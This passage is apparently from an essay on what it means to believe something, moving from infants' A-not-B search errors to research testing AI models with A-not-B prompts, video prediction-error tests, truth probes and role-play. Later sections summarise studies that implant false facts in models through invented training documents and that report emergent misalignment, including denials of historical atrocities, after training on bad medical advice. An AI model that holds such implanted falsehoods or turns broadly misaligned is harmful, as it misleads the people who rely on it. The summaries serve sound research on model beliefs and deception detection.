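An interpretivist looks for the beliefs that make the most sense of everything Mia does. If she believes the toy is at A, her delayed reach makes sense, but her looks towards B don't. A change of belief from B to A during the delay would explain both reaches, but not why she still looks towards B afterwards. The best interpretation is probably that she believes the toy is at B and sometimes reaches to A out of habit, since this treats only one of her four responses as a mistake.

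A weakness of this interpretation is that it doesn't help us predict the mistake. To do that, we have to know how long Mia has waited, how often she has reached to A and what the lids look like. Dennett's standard is predictability, and treating Mia as a believer predicts where she looks well enough but is a poor guide to where she reaches, so an interpretivist may have to call her a borderline believer about the toy.

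### Gradual understanding

So far the question has been whether Mia believes that this toy is at B now. A separate question is whether she understands that hidden objects stay where they are, and infants' understanding of that changes over months, not seconds. Schwitzgebel (1999), in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, argues that major changes in understanding are unlikely to happen in an instant, so children must often spend time between not understanding something and understanding it. He complains that research on object permanence largely ignores these periods. He recommends an account based on Ryle's, and contrasts it with the approach that separates what a child knows from how well she can perform.

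The best-known figures on the A-not-B error support gradual change less strongly than they seem to. In the study that followed infants over time, the share of correct searches kept rising between 7 and 14 months, but the group's average would have risen just as smoothly if each infant had switched overnight, at a different age, from always failing to always succeeding. Better evidence is that the delay needed to produce the error lengthens with age. An infant who succeeds after two seconds and fails after five is partway between always failing and always succeeding. A month later she will still be partway, but it will take a longer delay to make her fail.

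Someone who separates knowledge from performance can accept all this and say that only performance changes gradually. She would need to name something that stays the same while performance improves, or the claim only protects her view. The obvious candidate is infants' longer looking at impossible events. But if Rakoczy is right that a belief has to guide action, a state that appears only in looking is not yet the understanding that older children have.

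### Believing B and "alieving" A

The philosopher Tamar Gendler offers a way to avoid saying that people like Mia are in between. In 2008 she introduced the word *alief* for an automatic, habit-like state that links how something seems to a feeling and an urge to act. Her best-known example is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble and want to get off. Gendler says they believe they are safe and alieve that they are in danger. In her view, aliefs, unlike beliefs, respond to habit and association rather than evidence.

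Mia's reach to A fits this description quite well. The sight of the box and lids prompts a practised movement, and the urge to make it is stronger after more practice, at least over the first several trials. The urge also responds poorly to evidence. Dunn and Bremner's nine-month-olds tended to repeat the error, although each wrong search had shown them an empty well. If they had reached to A because they believed the toy was there, finding the well empty should have made them less likely to try it again after the next hiding at B.

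The other half of the description, that Mia believes the toy is at B, is harder to establish. A visitor on the walkway can tell us that it is safe, and she shows that she believes this by walking out. The evidence about Mia comes largely from where she looks, and her looking may be as automatic as her reaching. If so, she might have two conflicting aliefs and no belief.

Schwitzgebel would not separate the two states. He discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but act as if they thought otherwise, and he considers them in between believing it and not believing it. Gendler could say that they believe in equality but have a racist alief. Much depends on whether we give priority to what people say. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* opposes the view that people whose words and behaviour conflict believe what they say. That view doesn't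 apply to Mia, who says nothing, so alief is less useful for infants than for adults. Calling her habit an alief describes it well but leaves open what, if anything, the habit conflicts with.

### Does the infant really know?

Smith and Thelen reject the question of whether Mia *really* knows where the toy is, at least as people usually mean it. In their 2003 review, part of which Schöner's slides reproduce, they ask whether 10-month-olds know something different when they make the error from when they don't. They answer yes, if we think of knowledge as "made at a precise moment from multiple components". The components include the covers, the hiding, the delay, the infant's earlier reaches and the feel of her body. They add that no single piece of knowledge distinguishes 12-month-olds from 10-month-olds, because many causes can make the error appear or disappear.

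On this view, a list of what Mia does in each set of circumstances is a complete account of what she believes. Oddly, this implies that an infant can come to know where a toy is because someone has lifted her to her feet. Smith and Thelen could accept this, but most people would say that standing up helped her use knowledge she already had.

On a representationalist view, while Mia waits, she either retains the information that the toy is at B or has lost it, whichever way she then reaches. Her responses are evidence of what she has retained, as exam answers are evidence of what a student has learned. Moore describes the general disagreement as one between superficial accounts, which identify belief with a pattern in what people do and feel, and deep accounts, which identify it with whatever causes that pattern.

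The field model itself contains facts of the kind the representationalist wants. With no delay, a younger and an older infant may both reach to B, but only the older one has a peak of activation that would have lasted. A dispositionalist can reply that this is a difference in what each infant would do after a longer wait, so it already belongs on the list of the infant's dispositions. The two sides then agree about the infants but disagree about whether an infant's knowledge is the peak or the dispositions.

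Whether the question has a yes-or-no answer may even depend on the infant's age. At the robot's highest resting level, the peak at B stayed stable throughout the delay, so it makes sense to ask whether the peak was there. At a lower level, −9, activation at B was strong after 3 seconds but faded gradually and was gone by 7, and the robot became steadily more likely to turn to A. If a nine-month-old is like the robot at this lower level, we can say how much information about B she has left at any moment, but there is no exact moment when she stops knowing where the toy is.

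Researchers could test whether one record guides both looking and reaching. If it does, a distraction that weakens an infant's surprise when a toy hidden at B comes out of A should also make her less likely to reach for it at B. If her surprise and her reaching can each change without the other, she has no single record that could be her belief about the toy, and a representationalist would have to say which of her records counts.

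## Perseveration and object expectations in AI models

Researchers have adapted both infant methods to test AI systems. They test perseveration in language models, which take in text and continue it, and expectations about objects mostly in models that predict what comes next in a video.

### Questions whose answer is always A

*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) adapts the A-not-B task for language models. Each prompt contained 3 to 25 two-option multiple-choice questions with their correct answers, followed by another two-option question for the model to answer. In the A-not-B prompts, the correct answer was A for every example and B for the last question. The researchers compared these with prompts that lacked this pattern.

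They tested a large and a small model from each of two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | 3 ordinary examples | 3 examples, all A | 25 ordinary examples | 25 examples, all A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 36% | 28% | 24% |
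| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 22% | 36% | 6% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 66% | 68% | 50% | 28% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 64% | 88% | 86% | 92% |

The largest drop was Llama 3 8B's, from 36% to 6%, which Han and colleagues report as a fall of 83.3%. But guessing would get about 50%, so the model was already doing worse than chance with ordinary examples. It got 48% when the researchers gave it no examples and asked it to explain its reasoning. If a model can't solve a problem and the last 25 answers were all A, A is a reasonable guess. The arithmetic result is therefore weak evidence that a habit overrode the model's ability to solve the problems.

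Llama 3 8B's results on common-sense questions are better evidence. It answered 92% correctly after 25 ordinary examples, but only 62% after 25 examples whose answer was always A. It could evidently handle most of these questions, but the run of As made it get many of them wrong. On science questions, which all four models found easy, the pattern never changed accuracy by more than 6 percentage points.

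Han and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the error better. With 25 examples, accuracy across the four subjects fell by an average of 8.7% for the large models and 20.8% for the small ones, relative to ordinary prompts. But Llama 3 8B accounted for the small models' entire drop. Qwen 1.5 7B barely changed on average, while the larger Qwen model got worse.

The researchers attribute this exception to the smaller Qwen model's preference for the letter B. When they relabelled the options E and F and made E the answer to every example, the model's arithmetic accuracy fell by 41%. This makes their explanation plausible, but a fair comparison of sizes would require testing the larger Qwen model with the new labels too. Training also matters, since the older Llama 2 70B was more prone to the error than Llama 3 8B.

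More examples generally made the error worse, though less consistently in percentage points than in relative terms. With 3 examples, Qwen 1.5 72B's arithmetic accuracy was 2 points higher on all-A prompts than on ordinary ones, but with 25 it was 22 points lower. For Llama 3 8B, the all-A prompts' disadvantage shrank from 40 points to 30. Its relative fall grew only because its accuracy with ordinary examples fell too.

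In another version, the prompt had 80 examples, each question had five options, and the correct answer to the last question was always E. Both Llama 3 models did worse when the example answers were spread evenly over A to D than when they included E. No single answer dominated when E was missing, so the models were less likely to choose an option absent from the examples, as well as more likely to repeat a common one.

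These results are for models from 2024. There seems to be no published repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear to what extent newer models make the error.

Researchers have also tested language models on the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which a person must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that models did much worse than people and that their perseverative errors did not decrease with more turns under a new rule. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about models that also process images. The A-not-B results therefore don't show that language models in general can't switch.

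### How similar is this to the infants' error?

In both cases, an established response competes with information that favours a different one. But the written task has no hidden object and no delay, and the model has no body whose movements could leave a memory. The model has access to all the examples and the last question when it answers, so its error can't result from a memory of B fading.

The model also has to work out that the answer is B, whereas the infant has just watched the toy go there. A closer comparison would use only questions that the model always answers correctly without examples, with the correct option labelled B.

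The researchers wrote the earlier "A" answers into the prompt, so the model had not given them itself. In this respect it is like the infants in Diamond's and Evans's experiments who made the error even though they had only watched someone retrieve the toy from A.

Han and colleagues attribute the models' errors to weak inhibitory control, comparable to that of infants. This assumes that weak inhibitory control explains the infants' error, which is disputed. The dynamic field model makes the same error without a separate ability to hold back a response, and a language model might too. Topál's idea that infants learn a lesson from the hidings at A may fit language models better, since a model might treat a run of As as evidence about the next answer.

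The researchers also tested four mathematics students, two with each kind of prompt, and found almost no difference. Four people are too few to show how adults compare with the models, and these students had to solve the examples themselves, while the models were given the answers.

### Surprise as prediction error

Researchers apply the violation-of-expectation method to a video model by measuring its prediction errors. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA's encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and its predictor uses the numbers for the visible part of a video to predict those for a part the researchers have masked. Engineers call these lists representations, but this doesn't imply that anything in them stands for an object.

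V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos by improving these predictions. To test it, the researchers give it the first frames of a new video and calculate

$$\text{surprise} = \lVert p(f(\text{earlier frames})) - g(\text{later frames}) \rVert_1$$

$f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor, and $g$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the later frames give (0.5, 0.4), its surprise is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The researchers repeat this along the video and average the results. They then compare two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and count the model as correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

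"Surprise" here is just the researchers' name for the prediction error they calculate. Unlike a surprised infant, V-JEPA does nothing differently in this test when that error is high.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, another computer-generated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained networks, because some videos might be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. On IntPhys videos about object permanence, a smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 85.7%, compared with 51.4% for the untrained networks. But training gave no reliable advantage on solidity in GRASP or InfLevel-lab, or on collisions in GRASP.

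These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the number of earlier frames that gave each model its best result on each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one setting for all of GRASP and reported only about 51% for the original V-JEPA. A version that also learned from physical measurements over time reached about 58%.

### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a later, more realistic test that uses detailed scenes, often with a moving camera, in which objects go out of view for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that either does or doesn't have a brick on it, and then either changes direction or goes straight on. Going straight on is impossible with the brick there and expected without it, so a model can't succeed just by having a higher prediction error for one of the movements.

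| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not tested here | 96.4% |

The first four models predict video, while Gemini answers questions about it in words. Each model's score is its best from several settings. People also had a harder task than the video-predicting models, because they judged videos one at a time, while those models only had to rank the two videos in a pair.

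V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% shows that its success on IntPhys did not carry over to more complex scenes, but not that it lacks expectations about hidden objects. V-JEPA processes only about 3 or 4 seconds of video at a time, and Bordes and colleagues suggest that the greater demand on memory is an important reason for the drop. Like the similar defence of Piaget's theory, this explanation needs independent evidence that the understanding is there.

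### Other reasons for a high prediction error

Bogartz and colleagues argued that infants might look longer at the rotating screen because of its movement rather than because the event was impossible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a similar problem in V-JEPA 2. In their videos, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The impossible events were stopping over the opening and falling through the platform.

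V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. Suppose stopping adds $T$ to the error and impossibility adds $P$. The difference in error between the impossible and the possible video is then

$$\text{platform: } P - T \qquad\qquad \text{opening: } P + T$$

The first difference was negative and the second positive, so $T$ must be larger than $P$. On the platform, the model's surprise therefore appeared higher for the possible event. This pattern gives one correct answer for every two pairs, so a model that responded to every scene this way would score 50% on a balanced test like IntPhys 2.

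The ball's movement had a larger effect than impossibility, though impossibility may also have had some effect. The result comes from one kind of computer-generated scene. Still, it shows that a higher error on an impossible video is weak evidence unless researchers have tested the same movement in a scene where it is possible.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the model of the same name had a higher prediction error when an object suddenly jumped to another place. Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours also raised its error, even when the objects' positions and movements stayed the same, so a higher error doesn't necessarily mean that an object moved unexpectedly.

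Averaging over a whole video can also hide where the error comes from. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then tested a V-JEPA model partway through training on videos from cameras worn by young children. Using error averaged over the whole image, the model ranked 66 of 150 pairs correctly, with higher error for the impossible video, but in 19 of these the error at the marked place was not higher. In another 24 pairs, only the error at the marked place gave the correct ranking. This version of the model was below chance on both measures, so the figures are weak evidence about better models, but they show that a correct ranking can come from error in the wrong part of the scene.

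### Noticing and predicting

Two-year-olds sometimes fail to predict how physical events will turn out, even though much younger infants seem to find it odd when such events go wrong. Researchers can test prediction separately in models that generate video. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 such models pairs of nearly identical starting images that lead to different outcomes. In one pair, a box on a table rests just before the point at which it would fall off in one image and just past it in the other. A model passes only if it generates the right outcome for both images. Guessing would give 25%, and the best model averaged 18.3%.

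A model can score below 25% without consistently getting the outcomes backwards, because it fails every pair in which it shows the box staying put both times. The researchers also counted a video as wrong if its outcome was unclear or if the two AI judges disagreed. A separate test, which avoids these problems, moved the box in equal steps, only one of which changed the correct outcome. The video models changed their outcome about as often on the other steps as on that one.

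When the researchers told the models what should happen, the best score rose to 73.7%. The models could therefore often draw an outcome that they couldn't work out themselves. A model that answered in words from the same images was much better at changing its answer only when the outcome changed. A poor video doesn't mean that the image lacks the relevant information, or that no AI system can use it.

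### Built-in objects and learned objects

V-JEPA's designers did not tell it which parts of a scene belong to one object. Luis Piloto and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with PLATO, a system inspired by infant research. PLATO learns how objects behave, but as Bordes and colleagues note, its designers gave it masks that show which pixels belong to each object.

Garrido and colleagues conclude from their tests of V-JEPA, a network trained on video, that a system can acquire some understanding of physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Their results support this for simple scenes, if doing well on the tests counts as understanding. They don't show that infants learn the same way, since infants could be born with knowledge that the network has to learn.

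Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) give another example of learning without built-in objects in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a test about how objects move when a hand pushes, lifts or separates them. But in this test the model predicts one frame from another a fraction of a second earlier, and, as they point out, the test doesn't measure object permanence.

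A model without built-in object representations may still have learned them. Object representations are easier to study in PLATO, because its designers gave it a separate state for each object and can check what happens to that state when the object is hidden. In V-JEPA, information about an object may be spread over many numbers that also carry information about other things.

The surprise test doesn't settle whether V-JEPA keeps track of a hidden ball. The model might keep a record of where the ball is and use that to predict where the ball will come out. Or it might have learned that when a ball rolls behind a screen, a ball usually appears at the other side soon afterwards. The earlier frames are still in its input when it makes the prediction, so it can use them without keeping a record of the ball. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) argues more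 generally that telling possible events from impossible ones does not directly measure whether a model keeps track of an object.

According to that paper, when something leaves the view and comes back, current video generators usually show it as it was when it left, even if it should have changed in the meantime. A glass that was filling with water, for example, would come back no fuller. Such a model has kept some information about the glass, since it can draw the same one again, but it has not updated that information for the time the glass was out of view.

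A model can also contain information that its prediction error doesn't reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal activations, and it distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58% of the time. To find out whether a model represents a hidden object, researchers therefore have to look inside the model for information about the object's position and test whether changing that information changes the model's predictions.

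## When a language model counts as believing something

A language model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has produced one piece of behaviour, like an infant's reach to B. A representationalist will want to know which internal states produced the answer and what else those states affect. A dispositionalist or an interpretivist will want to know how the model responds to many related questions and tasks. Researchers have tested language models in both ways, and the results sometimes conflict.

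### Reading information with a probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. It recalculates these lists in a series of steps, called layers, and uses the last token's final list to predict the next token. The model computes new activations for each text, but its weights, the parameters it learned in training, normally stay the same.

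A probe is a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from the activations. To make a probe for truth, researchers give the model hundreds of sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They record the activations at the end of each sentence and train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones. A common kind of probe calculates

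$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and the probe learns $w$ (a list of multipliers) and $b$ (a constant). Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If $w$ is (2, −1) and $b$ is 0, activations of (1.5, 0.5) give $w\cdot h = 2.5$ and a probability of 92%. Activations of (0.2, 1.4) give $w\cdot h = -1$ and a probability of 27%.

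The probe has no access to the sentence, so if it classifies new sentences correctly, the activations must carry information that correlates with truth, at least for sentences of that kind. But this information may not be about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes that were right more than 80% of the time until the researchers added sentences containing "not", when accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

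*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained at early layers on simple sentences without "not" classified other such sentences almost perfectly, but labeled true negated sentences false and false ones true. At middle layers, the probes handled both kinds. Perhaps the early probes detected whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, which they also do in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France."

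### Testing whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that handles "not" correctly may read information that the model never uses. In that case the information isn't a representation, just as soreness in a runner's legs doesn't represent the run. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says most theories of what a mental state represents appeal to the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Probes test for information, but to test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does.

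The best-known early example is a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which Chalmers describes. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, to play Othello, then used probes to work out from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations for a black tile on one square to those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence of a representation than the probes' accuracy, because the moves changed as they should if the tile had changed color.

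It is harder to say how a belief should affect a language model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers make its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" more like those for a false sentence, it should recommend the newspaper. If it started writing nonsense, that would only show that the researchers had damaged it.

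Researchers usually make such a change by subtracting a multiple of $w$ from $h$. In the example with two numbers, subtracting $w$ once turns (1.5, 0.5) into (−0.5, 1.5), and the probe's probability falls from 92% to 8%. The drop follows from arithmetic alone, so it provides no evidence about the model, whose answers may stay the same.

Experiments with such changes have had mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most changes based on one kind of question made a small Llama model slightly more truthful, but a change based on what all the kinds had in common made it less truthful. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests a probe for people's birth years by copying the relevant part of the activations for one person into those for another and checking whether the model then gives the first person's decade of birth. The paper argues that probes tend to pick out features that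 fail such tests if nothing in their training discourages large multipliers.

The model may use the information even if the edit fails. The probe may have found the wrong part of the activations, or the model may store a second copy elsewhere.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether a representation inside a language model is enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

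- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about things the model has had a good chance to learn.
- Coherence: it should give consistent results for related sentences, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" scores the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

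Accuracy alone is too weak a criterion because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where truth correlates with other properties. A probe might instead detect whether most people in the West believe a sentence, or whether the sentence is easy to check online. Adding coherence doesn't fully solve this problem, since what most people believe is fairly coherent too.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but thought this would be too hard to test. They also want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well. This is a good reason to start with true beliefs, but a model trained only on falsehoods could still have beliefs.

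Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a standard for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, and say that a model with a more piecemeal way of tracking truth would still have beliefs in some sense. People may well store what they know about faces and what they know about arithmetic in different ways, and we still say they have beliefs about both. A model that lacks uniformity may likewise have beliefs, though researchers will need several probes to detect them.

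Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. They recommend looking inside language models partly because the models' behaviour is so limited. This was a better reason in 2024 than it is now, when people use language models as agents that take long series of actions.

### Stored facts and active thoughts

A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. Chalmers calls this a dispositional belief and distinguishes it from an active judgement, such as the thought that France has just won another medal. He suggests that a neural network encodes dispositional beliefs in its weights and active judgements in its activations. The weights do nothing until the model processes a text, like the memory trace in the field model before the infant prepares to reach.

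A truth probe cannot easily show what a model believed before anyone asked, because it works only when researchers give the model a sentence, and the model may then work out whether the sentence is true. If a probe shows that a model represents "112 is not divisible by 3" as true, the model may have added the digits while reading the sentence.

Researchers can also change a model's weights. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who learned that the tower was in Rome could use the fact in either direction. The model held the information less explicitly, much as someone might be able to type a bank code but not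 recite it.

Chalmers points out that even an active representation of a whole sentence need not be a belief. A model might represent a war as something that has happened, as a goal, or as something to suppose for the sake of argument. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists a model's attitudes over time, along with their contents and how confident the model is. Current probes fall well short of this, because researchers usually have to choose each sentence in advance and train a probe for it.

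In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which used a newer method, the Jacobian lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. It therefore tests for an effect on output from the start, whereas an ordinary probe only detects a correlation.

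Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the set of representations they found. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A representation that the model can use in so many ways is close to explicit.

The model doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts. When the researchers stopped it from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost more demanding abilities. So the weights can supply a correct answer without the fact first appearing in the J-space. If belief required a representation there, a model could correctly name the capital of France without believing that it is Paris. It seems more reasonable to say that the J-space contains some of what a model is thinking about than everything it believes. An active concept such as "France" isn't a belief either,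 because by itself it is neither true nor false.

### Patterns across many questions

Someone who thinks beliefs are patterns of dispositions can ignore most of this and look at what the model does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, if only behavioural and cognitive dispositions matter, any plausible version of dispositionalism implies that AI agents built on language models have beliefs. It argues the same for interpretivism. Schwitzgebel's account is more demanding because it also includes feelings, and it is much harder to establish whether language models feel anything. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) takes up this question for the model that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed a modified concept, "belief*", to sidestep questions about consciousness.

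In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models' answers fit together as they would if the models had beliefs. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. They wrote 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked in different ways how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked the model for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to take a bet.

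They then assumed that a single number, $z$, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. This number is the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to that decision, with $\beta$ positive so that a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. For example, a bet that pays 2 points for a win and costs 1 for a loss is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one third. If a model follows this rule with $\beta = 3$, it will take the bet 89% of the time when $z$ is 0.5, but only 11% of the time when $z$ is 0.2.

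Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the equation on two areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were less predictable, and their yes-or-no answers often depended on whether the prompt described the decision as a bet.

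This is good evidence that capable models don't just respond to the wording of each question. But a simple medical calculator could do equally well on the kidney cases by basing every answer on one risk score. Predicting a model's answers in three unrelated areas is more impressive, though the 16 prompts still test only a small part of what we expect from someone who believes that a patient is ill. Such a person might also worry about the patient, ask about his diet or be surprised by a normal test result.

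The study also bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. The researchers had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half the variation in the answers depended on the passage. Two conversations with the same model can therefore produce different beliefs, much as two people with the same education can believe different things. It may be clearer to ascribe a lasting belief about geography to the model and a belief about a particular werewolf to the conversation.

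### Teaching a model something false

Tests of ordinary knowledge can't easily separate what a model believes from what is true or widely accepted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching models false facts. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the 24 facts ranged from plausible events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to an inverse cube law of gravity.

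They compared three methods. One gave the model a persuasive prompt asserting the fact, and another edited particular facts in its weights. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

The researchers first tested whether the model would use the false fact when nobody mentioned it. After learning that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, it had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the prompt or the documents generally applied the fact, though less so if it was absurd. The direct edits mostly failed to make models apply it.

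The researchers next tested whether models would keep the fact when it was challenged. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second AI model argued against the fact over four turns. Models that had learned a fact from a prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents usually kept it unless it was very implausible. In a separate test, giving Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, more time to think made almost no difference.

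Finally, Slocum and colleagues used an ordinary truth probe. For most facts, it classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, both in models trained on documents and in models that had only received a prompt. A prompted model could pass the probe and still give up the claim when challenged, so the probe alone would have overstated how firmly the model believed it.

A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, along with 20 other facts that the researchers had not implanted. They trained a new probe to separate the true claims from the false, and tested it each time on a fact left out of its training. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

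Even when the stricter probe finds a difference, the model may not doubt the claim. The probe may be detecting where the model learned it, much as a student may remember that she learned one fact from a lecture and another from a book without trusting either less. The invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that.

Results were particularly mixed for the inverse cube law, which the trained model used to solve physics problems but identified as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For a dispositionalist, this is an in-between case like Geraldine's. A representationalist could say that the model has stored both this law and the correct one, and that the question affects which it uses, but would need some way to predict which one a question will lead it to use.

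### A model playing a role

Language models write in character very easily, so even consistent answers may come from a role rather than from belief. An actor playing a doctor may likewise answer medical questions confidently and consistently without believing anything he says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, and that their beliefs are much less stable than those of humans or animals.

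A dispositionalist has a fairly good reply. The actor stops prescribing medicine when the play ends, and if someone in the audience has a heart attack, he calls for a real doctor. His dispositions as a whole are those of someone who knows he is acting. A model that is only playing a role should likewise give different answers when the stakes, the task or the character change. If its answers stayed the same through all such changes, a dispositionalist would have no reason to say it was playing a role.

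A representationalist can also look for a difference inside the model. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models take on 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They tested false claims that people of the time accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used a truth probe to measure how far each method of getting a model to take on a character moved these claims from the average score for false sentences (0) towards the average for true ones (1). They also presented each claim as the model's own statement, then told it that many experts disagreed. Separately, they tested whether the model would reason from the claim.

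The table shows their results for Llama 3.3 70B. *Character examples* means training on 300 answers written in character. *Deeper character training* adds a written description of the character's outlook and the model's own reflections in character. *Emergent misalignment* is a broad change for the worse after training on a narrow kind of bad material, here bad medical advice.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
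|---|---|---|---|
| Character examples | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

With character examples alone, the model spoke convincingly as the character but usually withdrew the claim when challenged, often while staying in character. Both the probe and the challenges suggest that it was acting. After the deeper training, the model stood by its claims about as often as the misaligned one, although the probe had moved less than half as far. Its answers alone would not have revealed this difference. But the misaligned model faced different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

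The probe results also call for some caution. After the model was trained on character examples, the outdated claims scored 0.43 on average, just below the midpoint between false and true. Training had raised that average by only 0.05, so the claims already scored fairly high, about 0.38, before the model took on any character. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly measure how plausible or likely a sentence is. They found that the model was more likely to defend claims with higher scores, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.21).

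They also found that prompts barely changed what the model represented as true, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts often reversed the probe's classification. This may be because one set of prompts told the model to be Darwin, while the other was meant to convince it that a particular claim was true. The researchers also used different questions and read different layers, so neither study shows whether prompts in general change a model's beliefs.

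### When a model acts against its information

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases closer to the infants' error. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze presented as text. It had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate how the model represented its own location and whether it represented itself as having the key.

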